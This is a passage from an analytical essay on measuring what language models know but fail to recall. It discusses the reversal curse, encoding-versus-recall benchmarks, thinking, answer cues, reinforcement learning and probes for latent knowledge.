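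When the question followed the order of the training data, the largest model gave the right name for 96.7% of descriptions and the right description for 50% of names. The second figure is lower partly because the scoring required an exact match, which is harder to achieve with descriptions. When the question reversed the trained order, accuracy was 0.1% for one group and zero for the other.

A model with near-zero accuracy could still have partial knowledge if the right name had become somewhat more likely without becoming the top choice. So the researchers compared the probability of the right name, given the description, with that of a random name from the training data. They found no significant difference in any of twelve training runs, three for each of four model sizes, so drawing more samples wouldn't have helped. A larger dataset, a different model family, and a question-and-answer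 format didn't help either.

When Berglund and colleagues put the statement in the prompt instead of the training data, GPT-3 models of every size got nearly all the reverse questions right. The models could reverse a statement in the prompt, but not a fact stored in their weights. People also find it harder to recall things such as the alphabet backwards, but the researchers knew of no human case as stark as this one.

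"The Reversal Curse" tests GPT-4 on facts about real people. GPT-4 was asked for the parents of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film website IMDb. It answered correctly 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When it was then given each parent's name and asked for a child, it named the celebrity for only 33% of the pairs.

These percentages understate the gap. The researchers kept only the pairs for which GPT-4 had named the parent, so its forward success rate on those pairs was 100%. They also counted a reverse question as answered if at least one of ten tries was right, because a parent may have several children and the model might name a sibling first. Requiring a majority of correct tries would probably have given a lower reverse success rate.

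The celebrity test is weaker evidence about the cause, however, because the researchers didn't know which orders GPT-4 had seen in training. OpenAI may also have trained it not to reveal information about individuals, in which case it may have withheld some names it could have produced. Berglund and colleagues therefore ran the test on Llama-1 models, which had only been pre-trained, and found the same asymmetry.

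### Why training can store a fact in one direction only

During pre-training, a model predicts each token from the tokens before it. In symbols, the probability of a text made of tokens x₁ to x_L is

p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_L | x₁, …, x_{L−1})

Each factor depends only on the text to its left. Training on the sentence about Daphne Barrington makes the film's title more likely after her name, but it doesn't train the model to predict her name from the title. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) calls this training signal "intrinsically directional".

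Berglund and colleagues suggested that the training update is too "myopic" to store the link both ways in case the reverse question comes up later, because it improves only the prediction at hand. *DiffER* (2026) draws on earlier studies of model internals to give a similar account, in which parts of the network work as a one-way memory that can retrieve a value from its key but not the key from its value. In the same way, a printed phone book makes it easy to find a person's number from her name but impractical to find her name from the number.

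*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) proposed that the training objective at least partly causes the reversal curse. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) tested this more directly in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*. They used training methods that hide words anywhere in a sentence and have the model fill them in, so that it sometimes has to recover A while B is visible. On invented celebrities, this raised accuracy on reverse questions from near zero to 86% for a model that reads in both directions and 45% for one that reads from left to right. When the researchers never hid A, accuracy fell to zero on all three datasets where they could run this check.

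They then checked whether the successful models had merged the two directions into a single stored fact. The internal states for a fact and its reverse stayed far apart. They also trained a probe (a small classifier that reads information from a model's internal activations) to identify the step from a fact to its reverse. In the left-to-right model, the probe couldn't distinguish that step from the step to an unrelated fact. These results suggest that the models stored each direction separately, although Coda-Forno and colleagues note that their simple probe could have missed a more complicated link.

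Other recent work suggests that left-to-right models are not bound to fail. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, analysed a much simplified network with one layer. They proved that if it trains only on forward facts, then for a reverse question

score(correct answer) − score(any other candidate) = 0

so the network has no basis for preferring the right person, just as GPT-3 gave the right name no advantage over a random one. The researchers then added sentences that carry no information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice", and proved that the right answer now gets the highest score. With a pre-trained model of a billion parameters, the same trick raised success on reverse questions from near zero to as much as 50%, without any reversed facts in the training data.

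Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, got ordinary transformers (the type of network behind most language models) to reverse facts by representing each person as a single unit instead of a name made of several tokens. They trained the networks on facts about one set of people in both directions and facts about another set in only one direction. When tested on the missing directions, the networks usually ranked the right answer at or near the top. Wang and Sun suspect that with ordinary names, a network forms different representations of a person when the name is in its input and when the name is its output, and that the representations of people with similar names interfere with one another during training.

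The reversal curse seems to come from the way models usually learn rather than from a hard limit on what such networks can store. Still, if a model that learned in the usual way has weights that link Cruise to Pfeiffer but not Pfeiffer to Cruise, its failure on the reverse question is a capability failure, even though an evaluator can easily get the same fact out of it by asking about Cruise.

With real training data, an evaluator usually can't tell whether the reverse link is missing, because many texts state a fact in both orders. An article may introduce Valentina Tereshkova as the first woman in space and begin its next sentence with "As the first woman in space, Tereshkova". *RECALL* (2025) reports that such repetition can help a model get from later text back to earlier text. But most facts appear in few documents, so Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training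 to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, expected missing reverse links to persist even in models trained on the entire internet.

### Encoding, recall and recognition

Calderon and colleagues designed their study to separate facts a model never stored from facts it stored but can't retrieve, the "empty shelves" and "lost keys" of the study's title. In their terms, a model encodes a fact if it can reproduce the fact in a context like the text it learned from. Recall means producing an encoded fact in answer to a question, and recognition means picking the correct answer from several options.

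The researchers took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to include in training data. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, write ten questions about each fact, and used web searches to discard questions with more than one good answer. One fact concerns the Scottish band Love and Money, which the bassist Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of another band, Friends Again. The ten questions fall into four groups:

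| What they test | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding | 2 | The start of the Wikipedia article, cut off just before Paterson's name |
| Direct recall questions | 2 | Which bassist formed Love and Money with the three from Friends Again? |
| Reverse recall questions | 2 | Which band did Bobby Paterson form with the three from Friends Again? |
| Recognition | 4 | The four recall questions, each with four possible answers |

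The article mentions the band before the bassist, so a direct question names the band and asks for the bassist, while a reverse question names the bassist and asks for the band. The encoding questions are priming tasks, which give the model the original text as a cue. In one, the model continues the text. In the other, it reads the same text and then answers a question about the missing name.

The definitions use the question grade and the threshold τ, set at 0.5:

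- A fact is encoded if g(q) > τ for at least one of the two priming tasks.
- A fact is known if g(q) > τ for every one of the four recall questions.

Calderon and colleagues intended this difference. They argue that one success close to the original text is enough to show that the fact is stored, but that knowledge should survive a change of wording or direction. They measured encoding with thinking turned off, so that the model couldn't work out the answer, and measured recall both with and without thinking.

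### What thirteen models could recall

The study tested 13 models, graded more than four million answers, and sorted each fact into one of five knowledge profiles. The table gives the percentage of facts in each profile for two of the strongest models tested and for the largest and smallest of Google's open Gemma 3 models.

| Profile | Encoded | Known | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
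|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 85.2 |

The strongest models, such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% directly, according to the results section (the introduction gives 25–33%). Even with thinking, they could not recall 11–12%. The pattern held at other values of τ, up to 0.99.

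Between the 1B and 27B versions of Gemma 3, encoding failures fell from 85% to 23% of facts, while the share that were encoded but not directly recalled grew to about 40%. Calderon and colleagues conclude that size mainly improves what a model stores, and not necessarily what it can access. Their figures also support a more favourable reading. A model can only fail to recall facts it has stored, so recall failures had room to grow as encoding improved. Among the facts each model had encoded, the share it recalled without thinking rose from about 6% to 47%.

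The failures were concentrated in facts from little-read Wikipedia pages. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts, those from the least-viewed fifth of the pages, and 99.5% of the popular facts, those from the most-viewed fifth. Among the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones. The strongest models in this benchmark had stored most of the rare facts but often couldn't produce them when asked, whereas earlier researchers had usually attributed errors on rare facts to missing knowledge.

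The reversal curse also appeared, but it was much milder than with invented people. GPT-5 passed the direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded and the reverse questions for 74%. Twelve of the 13 models did worse on the reverse questions. The effect is probably smaller here because many of these facts appear in the training data in several documents and in both orders. In multiple choice, however, nine models did better on the reverse questions, and the other four did about equally well on both.

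Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. It raised GPT-5's results by 12 points on direct questions and 19 on reverse ones, which cut the gap from 9 points to 2. For Gemini 3 Pro, it raised recall by 11.3 points on popular facts and 20.1 on rare ones. Models trained to think recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly, compared with no more than about 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. Calderon and colleagues take this as a sign that thinking mostly helps a model retrieve facts it has stored, and compare it to trying to recall a word on the tip of one's tongue.

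The benefit was not universal. The Gemma 3 models had no special training in thinking, so the researchers prompted them to reason before answering. This made the three larger models more likely to be right at least once in eight tries, but less likely to be right nearly every time.

Each recall question came in two versions, one close to the article's language and one more conversational. The researchers ran 104 comparisons of success rates on the two versions across the whole benchmark, covering every model with and without thinking, and found no significant differences after correcting for the number of tests. This suggests that the overall percentages don't depend much on wording. But a rewording that caused a model to lose 50 facts and gain 50 others would leave its success rate unchanged, so an evaluator who wants to know whether a model could have answered a particular question still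 has to try it in other words.

### "Some question" and "every question"

A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tasks, and as known only if it passes all four. Passing all four is much harder than passing one of two, even for a model that is equally good at every question.

Suppose a model has a true success rate of 0.6 on each of the six questions about a fact. With eight independent samples per question and τ at 0.5, it passes any one of them with probability 0.594. The probability that it passes at least one of the two priming tasks is

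1 − (1 − 0.594)² ≈ 0.84

and the probability that it passes all four recall questions is

0.594⁴ ≈ 0.12

The evaluator will find the fact encoded but not known about 73% of the time. It will look like a lost key, although the model is no worse at the recall questions than at the priming tasks. The same calculation for other success rates shows that the effect is largest in the middle of the range:

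| True success rate on each question | Passes one question | Passes at least one of two | Passes all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.001 |
| 0.6 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.12 |
| 0.8 | 0.94 | 0.997 | 0.79 |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 0.99997 | 0.98 |

Drawing hundreds of answers per question would remove this noise, and a model with a true rate of 0.6 would pass every question. But the choice between "some" and "every" still matters when success rates differ between questions. A model that is right 90% of the time on direct questions and 30% on reverse ones will pass the "some" rule and fail the "every" rule, however many samples the evaluator draws.

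GPT-5 passed both direct questions for about 83% of the facts it encoded, but all four recall questions for only about 65%. If passing the direct questions were enough to count as knowing a fact, about half of the encoded facts that GPT-5 failed to recall would count as known. The comparisons between direct and reverse questions, and between rare and popular facts, are more reliable because they apply the same rule to both sides.

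The result of the "knew better" test can also depend on what counts as knowing a fact. With thinking turned off, GPT-5 fell short of direct recall on about 38% of the facts. If reproducing a fact in some priming task is enough, it knew nearly nine-tenths of those, and its failures on them count as misalignment. If it has to pass every question, it knew none of them, because failing any question means it didn't know the fact. A consistent failure could then never count as misalignment. The Codex definition avoids this problem by counting latent capacity, but the "every" rule brings it back whenever the failed question is one the model has to pass.

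### What success in another form proves

Calderon and colleagues take the multiple-choice results as evidence that models hold the link in both directions and only have trouble recalling it in reverse. But recognizing the right answer doesn't require a reverse link. Someone who has a phone number and four possible names can look up each name in the phone book and see which number matches. Similarly, a model with only a forward link from Love and Money to Bobby Paterson could in effect check each of the four bands. This would explain why the reverse disadvantage disappears when the options are shown, and it fits the separate entries that Coda-Forno and colleagues describe. A cleaner test would train a model on invented facts in one order only, then ask multiple-choice questions in the other.

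A model can also eliminate wrong answers without knowing the right one. The direct question about the bassist offers Bobby Paterson, James Grant, Neil Cunningham and Stuart Kerr. The question asks who joined the people from Friends Again, so a model that knows Grant and Kerr were both in that band can rule them out, even if it has never heard of Paterson. If it then picks at random between the two remaining names, it will pass the majority threshold about 36% of the time, compared with about 3% for a blind guess among four. The reverse version makes elimination even easier, because it offers "Friends Again" as an answer to a question that already mentions Friends Again as a different band.

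The priming tasks have a similar weakness. The text before the missing name averages 116 words and may narrow the possibilities enough for a good guess. Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent this by selecting facts that were hard to guess and turning thinking off. Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model, encoded only about 14% of the facts, so the text evidently doesn't give most answers away. But GPT-5 is presumably much better at guessing, so it may have inferred some of the facts it seemed to have encoded. An evaluator could estimate how many by running the same tasks on articles about events after the model's training ended, since any success there would have to come from inference.

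Both priming tasks also follow the order of the article. The researchers left out reverse versions because they tended to be too easy and the text often contained the answer. So when they count the fact about Love and Money as encoded, they have only shown that the model can get from the band to the bassist. If a model has to store the reverse direction separately, it could fail the reverse question because it never stored that direction. The researchers also repeated their analysis without limiting it to encoded facts, and the reverse questions were still harder. This addresses the concern that they had selected facts that favour direct questions, but it doesn't establish that the model stored the reverse direction.

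The results with thinking are better evidence that the model can get from Paterson to the band, because it has to produce the band's name itself. Even so, it might have no direct link from Paterson to the band, and could instead list Scottish bands of the 1980s and check each for a bassist called Paterson, which would again need only forward links. This may not matter much for the "knew better" test, since a model that can reliably find the answer this way is able to give it. But the verdict then depends on what the model could do with time to think, and it may have had no such time when it gave the original wrong answer.

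All of these figures are based on Wikipedia, and Calderon and colleagues say their findings may not extend to other sources. Even the rare facts in their benchmark were prominent enough for an encyclopedia article. A clause in a local by-law or a number in a small company's accounts may have appeared in a model's training data only once, or never. If the model gets one of those wrong, the 95–98% encoding rate is no reason to presume it had stored the right answer.

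## How much help an evaluator may give

To show that a model knew a fact it got wrong, an evaluator has to change something and then get the right answer. The change might be a new wording, time to think, a hint or further training. Under the Codex definition, any of these counts if it draws on abilities the model already has, but with enough help, any model will look knowledgeable. Suppose a model says the 1900 Olympics took place in London, and the evaluator then asks, "It was Paris, wasn't it?" The model will probably agree, but its agreement won't show whether it knew the answer beforehand.

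### Rewording the question

Barnes checked a reworded prompt by asking whether the change would help a person do better. "The 1900 Olympics took place in the city of" passes this check, because someone who doesn't know the host city can't finish the sentence either. If the model finishes it with "Paris", it must have supplied the name itself. "Which European capital hosted the 1900 Olympics?" fails, because it rules out most of the world's cities. Opening the question with "Bonjour" also fails, because it hints at France, though an evaluator could easily overlook the hint.

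The result of the check depends on which person the evaluator imagines. Someone with the name on the tip of her tongue would do better if told to take her time, even though this gives her no information about Paris. Someone who never learned the answer gains little from extra time but a lot from a hint, so she is the better person to imagine when checking whether a change adds information.

Turning a question around, as with Tom Cruise and his mother, isn't a rewording in this sense, because the two questions have different answers.

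An evaluator can also add information without noticing, by trying many wordings and keeping the one that works. If a model knows nothing about a fact, and each wording has an independent 2% chance of producing the right answer by luck, an evaluator who tries 50 wordings will find at least one that works about 64% of the time. None of the 50 would help a person answer the question, but the evaluator used the correct answer to choose among them. Drawing more samples with the chosen wording would expose a lucky draw, but not a wording that happens to push the model towards the correct answer. It is safer to choose the wording using other questions and then apply it to this one.

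### Time to think

An evaluator who turns on thinking adds no facts, since the model writes the extra text itself, but thinking can bring out answers that the model would hardly ever give without it. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) studied Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, which all let the user switch thinking on and off. Each model uses the same network in both modes, so any improvement has to come from better use of what it has stored.

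They sampled up to 100 answers to each of 2,000 short factual questions. All three models did better with thinking, and the gap often widened as the number of tries grew. If thinking had only made fairly likely answers more likely, the models should have done about as well without it when given many tries. More varied answers would also raise the chance of a lucky hit in 100 tries, but in their own study, Calderon and colleagues ruled out variety as the main reason that thinking helped the models trained to do it.

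Most of the questions did not require multi-step reasoning. In SimpleQA-Verified, one of the two question sets, 90% of the questions ask for a single fact. The more complex ones did not clearly benefit more from thinking, though there were too few to be sure. The researchers therefore looked for other explanations for why thinking helped, using Gemini 2.5 Flash.

One explanation is that a network does some computation for every token it processes, so a longer text allows more computation before the answer, even if the text is meaningless. The researchers replaced the model's thinking with "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions, whose questions follow simple templates. Writing "Let me think." only once helped less, so the length mattered. On SimpleQA-Verified,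 performance improved up to about 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined, and no amount of filler worked as well as real thinking.

The rest of the benefit seems to come from related facts that the model recalls while thinking, which Gekhman and colleagues call factual priming. They had another model list the facts mentioned in the thinking and remove any that restated the question or linked the answer to it. With thinking turned off, Gemini 2.5 Flash did much better when given the remaining facts than when given meaningless text of similar length. For example, when asked for the tenth king of Nepal without thinking, it named Jitari Malla. After reading its own list of the other kings, it correctly named Birendra, although the researchers had deleted the statement that he was the tenth. They kept some other mentions of answers, however, so a few lists may still have included the correct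 answer.

The list of kings would have been a hint if an evaluator had supplied it, but the model wrote it, so the information was already in the model. An evaluator therefore has to check who supplied the help as well as what it contained.

Thinking can also lead a model away from an answer. On EntityQuestions, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly in 71.1% of the runs in which every fact in its thinking was true, but in only 32.2% of those with at least one false fact. Part of this gap arises because hard questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers. The gap shrank but remained when the researchers compared runs on the same question. Even this comparison can't prove that the false facts caused the wrong answers, since a run that is already going wrong may produce both. Still, a wrong answer after thinking doesn't prove that the model lacked the relevant fact.

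Models also do not necessarily think in the way that best helps them recall facts. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, tested four models trained to reason, with and without an added instruction to think step by step. The instruction is unnecessary in mathematics and coding, but it improved the models' recall of facts. An evaluator who turns on thinking and sees no improvement may therefore only need to ask for it differently.

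### The first piece of the answer

People who can't quite recall a word they know often can when they hear its first sound. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tried the equivalent on 16 open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with between 270 million and 72 billion parameters. They started the model's response with the first token of the correct answer, which for "Birendra" might be "Bir", and let the model continue. They left out single-token answers because the cue would have been the whole answer.

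On three sets of English questions, the cue corrected between 21.6% and 48.6% of each model's errors. For all but the three weakest models, the figure was between 40% and 50%, with no clear advantage for larger ones. The cue also turned some correct answers into wrong ones, but every model gained at least three times as many correct answers as it lost.

The cue worked best when the model had been close to choosing the right token itself. The researchers ranked all possible first tokens by the probability the model had given them before it saw the cue:

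| Rank of the correct first token | Share of all errors | Corrected by the cue |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 7.4% | 5.5% |
| 2nd to 5th | 21.6% | 65.5% |
| 6th to 50th | 30.0% | 50.7% |
| 51st to 1,000th | 27.4% | 37.5% |
| Below 1,000th | 13.6% | 30.3% |

In the top row, the model had already started correctly and gone wrong later, so the cue changed almost nothing. In the bottom row, the model had given the right start almost no probability, but the cue corrected nearly a third of the errors. This could mean that the fact was stored but very hard to retrieve, or that the cue revealed the answer.

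Sok and colleagues recognise this problem. Someone who hears that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess Paris without knowing it. In English, the first token was about three or four characters long on average, and longer cues helped more. Longer pieces of the answer give away even more. When the researchers kept adding correct tokens, up to the complete answer, they could correct 81–85% of the errors of the largest models, but they warn against treating success with the longer pieces as recall. (Even the complete answer doesn't always work, because a model may carry on writing and turn "Cow" into "Cowpox".)

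Some of their simpler controls don't show whether a model already knew the answer. A random first token made every model less accurate, a plausible but wrong one also lowered accuracy, and a neutral opening such as "Given the question, my answer is:" made almost no difference. So the cue has to be correct to help, but a correct cue would also help a model that was only guessing.

They therefore designed a control to distinguish recognizing the answer from using the information in the cue. It uses questions for which the correct first token was not among the model's leading candidates. Suppose the answers to two questions are Paris and London. The model gets each question twice, once with the start of "Paris" and once with the start of "London". Both starts suit a question about a city, and the researchers matched them so that the model had assigned them about equal probability beforehand.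 Each start is correct for one question and wrong for the other, so any effect of one start being easier to continue cancels out. The model should continue both starts with equal confidence if the cue works only by narrowing the options, but with more confidence after the correct start if it has some memory of the answer.

The four models that took this test changed their answers about equally often after either start. But they continued the correct start more confidently on 60–67% of questions, against 50% expected by chance. This is good evidence that the models had some memory of the answers, although the effect is modest. If a model recognised the correct start on some questions and was equally likely to favour either start on the rest, it would have recognised the correct start on only 20–33% of questions. The matching used seven broad types of answer, such as people and places. Matching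 by narrower types in one model gave a similar result. Even so, a model that remembers only something about the answer, such as which country a person came from, might still prefer the correct start.

Results with thinking provide more support. Given 16 attempts at each error, with thinking but no cue, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model succeeded at least once on 62% of the errors that the cue had corrected, compared with 47% of all its errors. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 77% and 59%. A model can easily succeed once in 16 attempts by luck, so the difference between the two groups of errors is more informative than the absolute numbers.

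The researchers had the smaller of these Llama models try all 36 letters and digits as the first character of its answer, then choose among the resulting answers using its own probabilities. At least one answer was correct for 64% of questions, but this method raised accuracy by only about two percentage points. When the model had initially chosen a wrong first character, it usually continued the right one more confidently than the typical alternative, but it continued the right one more confidently than its own wrong choice in only 40% of cases.

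### A little fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can bring out an ability that no prompt can, but it can also teach the model new facts. The Codex definition's limit on the amount of data is very loose, since a developer could fine-tune a model on an entire encyclopedia and still use only a small fraction of the amount of data used in pre-training. Very little data can be enough to teach a specific fact. Berglund and colleagues taught GPT-3 about each invented person with only 30 sentences.

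The discussion of Barnes's post produced no precise definition of minimal fine-tuning. Later experiments suggest that the content of the training data is a more useful criterion than the amount. If the data include nothing about the fact in question, training can't have taught the model that fact directly, even with thousands of examples.

Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) applied this criterion strictly in *Beyond Reasoning*. They searched for the training questions most similar to each test question, and removed the test question if a language model judged that any of them asked for the same fact. This removed 310 of the 3,610 test questions in Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches. A test question could stay if a training question was about the same person but asked for a different fact.

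Keeping the facts separate doesn't rule out every kind of teaching. If many of the questions ask for people's occupations, and "politician" is usually a good guess in the training data, the model will do better on new questions of this kind even if it knew nothing about the people. An evaluator could measure this by including questions about invented people in the test, since any improvement on those would have to come from better guessing.

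Under these conditions, ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers had little effect. Yang and colleagues trained three models with seven or eight billion parameters on up to 10,000 questions. Accuracy rose by less than three percentage points on average across the models and the three question sets where they had a reasonable chance of success. The models quickly learned the answers in the training data, but this did not help them much with other facts.

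### Rewarding the model's own correct answers

Reinforcement learning improved recall much more in the same study. In this kind of training, the model produces its own answers, and the developer adjusts it to make the rewarded ones more likely. Yang and colleagues had the model answer each question five times without any thinking. A correct answer received a reward of 1 and a wrong one received 0. The training method then scored each answer relative to the other four:

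score = (reward − average reward of the five) / standard deviation of the five rewards

If one of the five is correct, it scores about 2 and the others about −0.5, so the training strengthens the correct answer and weakens the wrong ones. If all five are wrong, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from them. The model therefore gets no correct answer to learn from unless it produces one itself.

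On test questions that shared no facts with the training data, accuracy rose sharply:

| Natural Questions | Before | After fine-tuning on correct answers | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.2% | 29.5% | 46.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 22.8% | 25.4% | 36.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.4% | 23.7% | 34.1% |

The average improvement across Natural Questions and two other sets was about ten points. Larger Qwen2.5 models, with up to 72 billion parameters, improved by a similar amount on Natural Questions. Taking the most common of 32 answers from the untrained models barely helped, because the right answer was often among them but seldom the most common.

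Yang and colleagues argue that the training made stored facts easier to reach and did not add new ones. Before training, they sampled 128 answers to each test question. Among the questions the model got wrong when it always chose the most likely token, training corrected about 84% if the right answer had appeared in at least 65 of the samples, about 52% if it had appeared in 9 to 16, and still 6–13% if it had never appeared. After training, the models did about as well with one or two tries as they had with 16 or 32 before. With 256 tries, the difference between the trained and untrained models mostly disappeared, which suggests that the untrained models could already produce many of these answers occasionally.

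The models showed no real improvement on SimpleQA, a set so hard that they began at about 4–5%. This fits the same account, since training can't strengthen correct answers that the models never produce.

Together these results make a good case, but better guessing could explain part of them. Lucky guesses will also turn up within 256 tries, so a correct answer by then could come from either luck or a memory that is hard to retrieve. The model may also have improved partly by learning what kind of answer was wanted. Sok and colleagues put five worked examples in the prompt, and Llama 3.1 8B scored about 40% on Natural Questions without any training. Yang and colleagues used no examples, and the same model started at 30%. The comparison is rough because the two studies graded answers differently, but examples about unrelated facts may account for a good part of the 16-point gain.

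An evaluator should also ignore any improvement on the training questions, because the rewards can teach the model those facts. A model that has no information about whether a village is in France or Spain will sometimes answer "Spain", and if only that answer is rewarded, it will learn where the village is. This also complicates the study's surprising finding that the most useful training questions were those whose correct answer had never appeared in 128 samples. Training on these questions alone produced about 83% of the full improvement. The researchers explain that rare correct answers appeared during training and were reinforced. Some of these answers were presumably recalled, but others may have been lucky guesses that the model learned because they were rewarded.

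### Whether the model could have answered at the time

A right answer obtained with help may show that the model could have answered correctly in the original situation, or only that the information was somewhere in its network. Which of these it shows depends on whether the model had the same help when it gave the wrong answer.

A correct answer after a neutral rewording is the strongest evidence that the model could have answered the original prompt. The network is unchanged, the model has no more time, and the new prompt adds no useful information. A correct answer after worked examples about unrelated facts is nearly as good, provided the original request made clear what kind of answer the user wanted.

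Whether an evaluator may let the model think before answering depends on whether the model could have done so originally. If the model was free to think but answered immediately, it could have done better, but it had no such opportunity if the operator had turned thinking off and asked for a one-word reply. The experiment with "Let me think." shows that some answers need more computation, which a model can't make up for by being more willing to help.

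If a model answers correctly once an evaluator supplies the right first token, that usually shows only that the answer was stored. The model didn't have this cue when it first answered, and the search through letters and digits suggests that it would rarely have found the right start alone. Similarly, if a woman at a party can't remember a colleague's name until someone says "Mar…", nobody accuses her of having withheld it. The exception is when the right start was already among the model's leading candidates, because it would then sometimes have answered correctly without help.

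Correct answers after fine-tuning or reinforcement learning also show only that the information was stored, because training changes the network. Even that conclusion requires the evaluator to rule out better guessing. The Codex definition still counts latent capacity as capability, however hard it is to reach. If Yang and colleagues' training is taken as proof of capability, this definition would reclassify Llama 3.1 8B's failures on at least 16 of every 100 Natural Questions from incompetence to misalignment.

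One argument for accepting that result is that the training supplied none of the missing facts and rewarded only correct answers, so the original shortfall could reflect what the developers had trained the model to do rather than what it had stored. But this is a criticism of the developers' training. The original Llama could not retrain itself before answering a user who asked one of those questions.

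## Knowledge found inside the model but absent from its answers

Rewording, cueing and retraining all end with the model writing the right answer. Researchers can also look for the answer in the network's internal activity, and they sometimes find signs of it even when the model never writes it.

### How a probe works

A language model passes each token through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for that token, usually thousands of them, called activations. These hold the results of the model's computation so far, and the last layer's activations determine the probability of each possible next token. Anyone with a copy of the model can record its activations.

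A probe is a separate and much smaller program that tries to read one property from a list of activations, such as whether the statement the model has just read is true. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

p = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b)

The h values are the activations, the w values and b are numbers that the probe learns, and the function σ converts any total to a value between 0 and 1. To train the probe, researchers run the language model on statements they know to be true or false, then adjust w and b, without changing the language model, until p is high for the true statements and low for the false ones. The learned w values define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far new activations lie along it.

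High accuracy on new statements shows that the activations contain something that correlates with truth in the test data, which need not be truth itself. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) describe testing another team's probes, which were over 80% accurate on a set of common facts. The set had sentences like "Paris is the capital of France" but none like "Paris is not the capital of France". When they added negated sentences, accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, about the same as guessing.

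More test data of the same kind won't expose this problem. If the true answer and the answer a model has been told to give are always the same in the data, a probe for either one will pass. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) argues that only cases where the two differ can show what the probe measures.

### The search for latent knowledge

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, started the search for what a model knows as distinct from what it writes. They wanted a method that would work even when people couldn't label the right answers, so they relied on consistency. They trained a probe to find a direction in the model's activations along which "yes" and "no" to the same question get probabilities that add up to 1, without both being near 0.5. The probe averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers.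 A prompt full of wrong answers cut one model's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9% but did not reduce the probe's accuracy.

Many things besides knowledge are consistent in this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy the conditions perfectly. They also added a sentence to film reviews giving the randomly chosen opinion of a character called Alice. The method then detected whether Alice thought the review was positive instead of whether it actually was.

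Researchers have since had more success with labelled examples. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2025) reported that models' internal states hold much more information about truthfulness than earlier work had recognised. But a probe that detects errors may only be detecting that the model is unsure, and a model can be unsure of a wrong answer without having any idea of the right one.

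### Knowing as ranking

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, therefore defined knowledge in terms of many possible answers to the same question. Some method gives each answer a score, and the model's knowledge according to that method is

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer)

The full definition averages K over different wordings of the question. If K is 1, every correct answer outranks every incorrect one, and the researchers say the model knows the fact perfectly.

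An external scoring method may use only the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens. The researchers tried three: the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True), the probability the model assigns to the answer being correct. An internal method may also use the model's activations. The researchers used a linear probe, applied after the model had processed the question and a proposed answer. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal method gives a clearly higher average K than every external one.

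One of their questions asks which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. There were two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs. Google's Gemma 2 9B produced these rankings:

| Scoring method | Top answer | K |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | BMW | 3/8 |
| Probability adjusted for length | BMW | 2/8 |
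| P(True) | BMW Group and Volvo Buses, tied | 5/8 |
| Probe | Volvo Buses | 8/8 |

The probe's perfect result is less impressive than it sounds, because K depends only on the order of the answers, not on the margins between them. The probe gave "Volvo Buses" a probability of only 0.465 of being correct, and "Volvo" only 0.080, just ahead of "BMW Group" at 0.065.

The study covered about 1,700 questions and three models: Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The questions asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author. The answers are hard to guess. For each question, the researchers took the model's greedy answer and 1,000 samples at a temperature of 1, and had another language model grade them. They added the correct answer from the dataset if the model hadn't produced it. They used only one wording per question to save computation.

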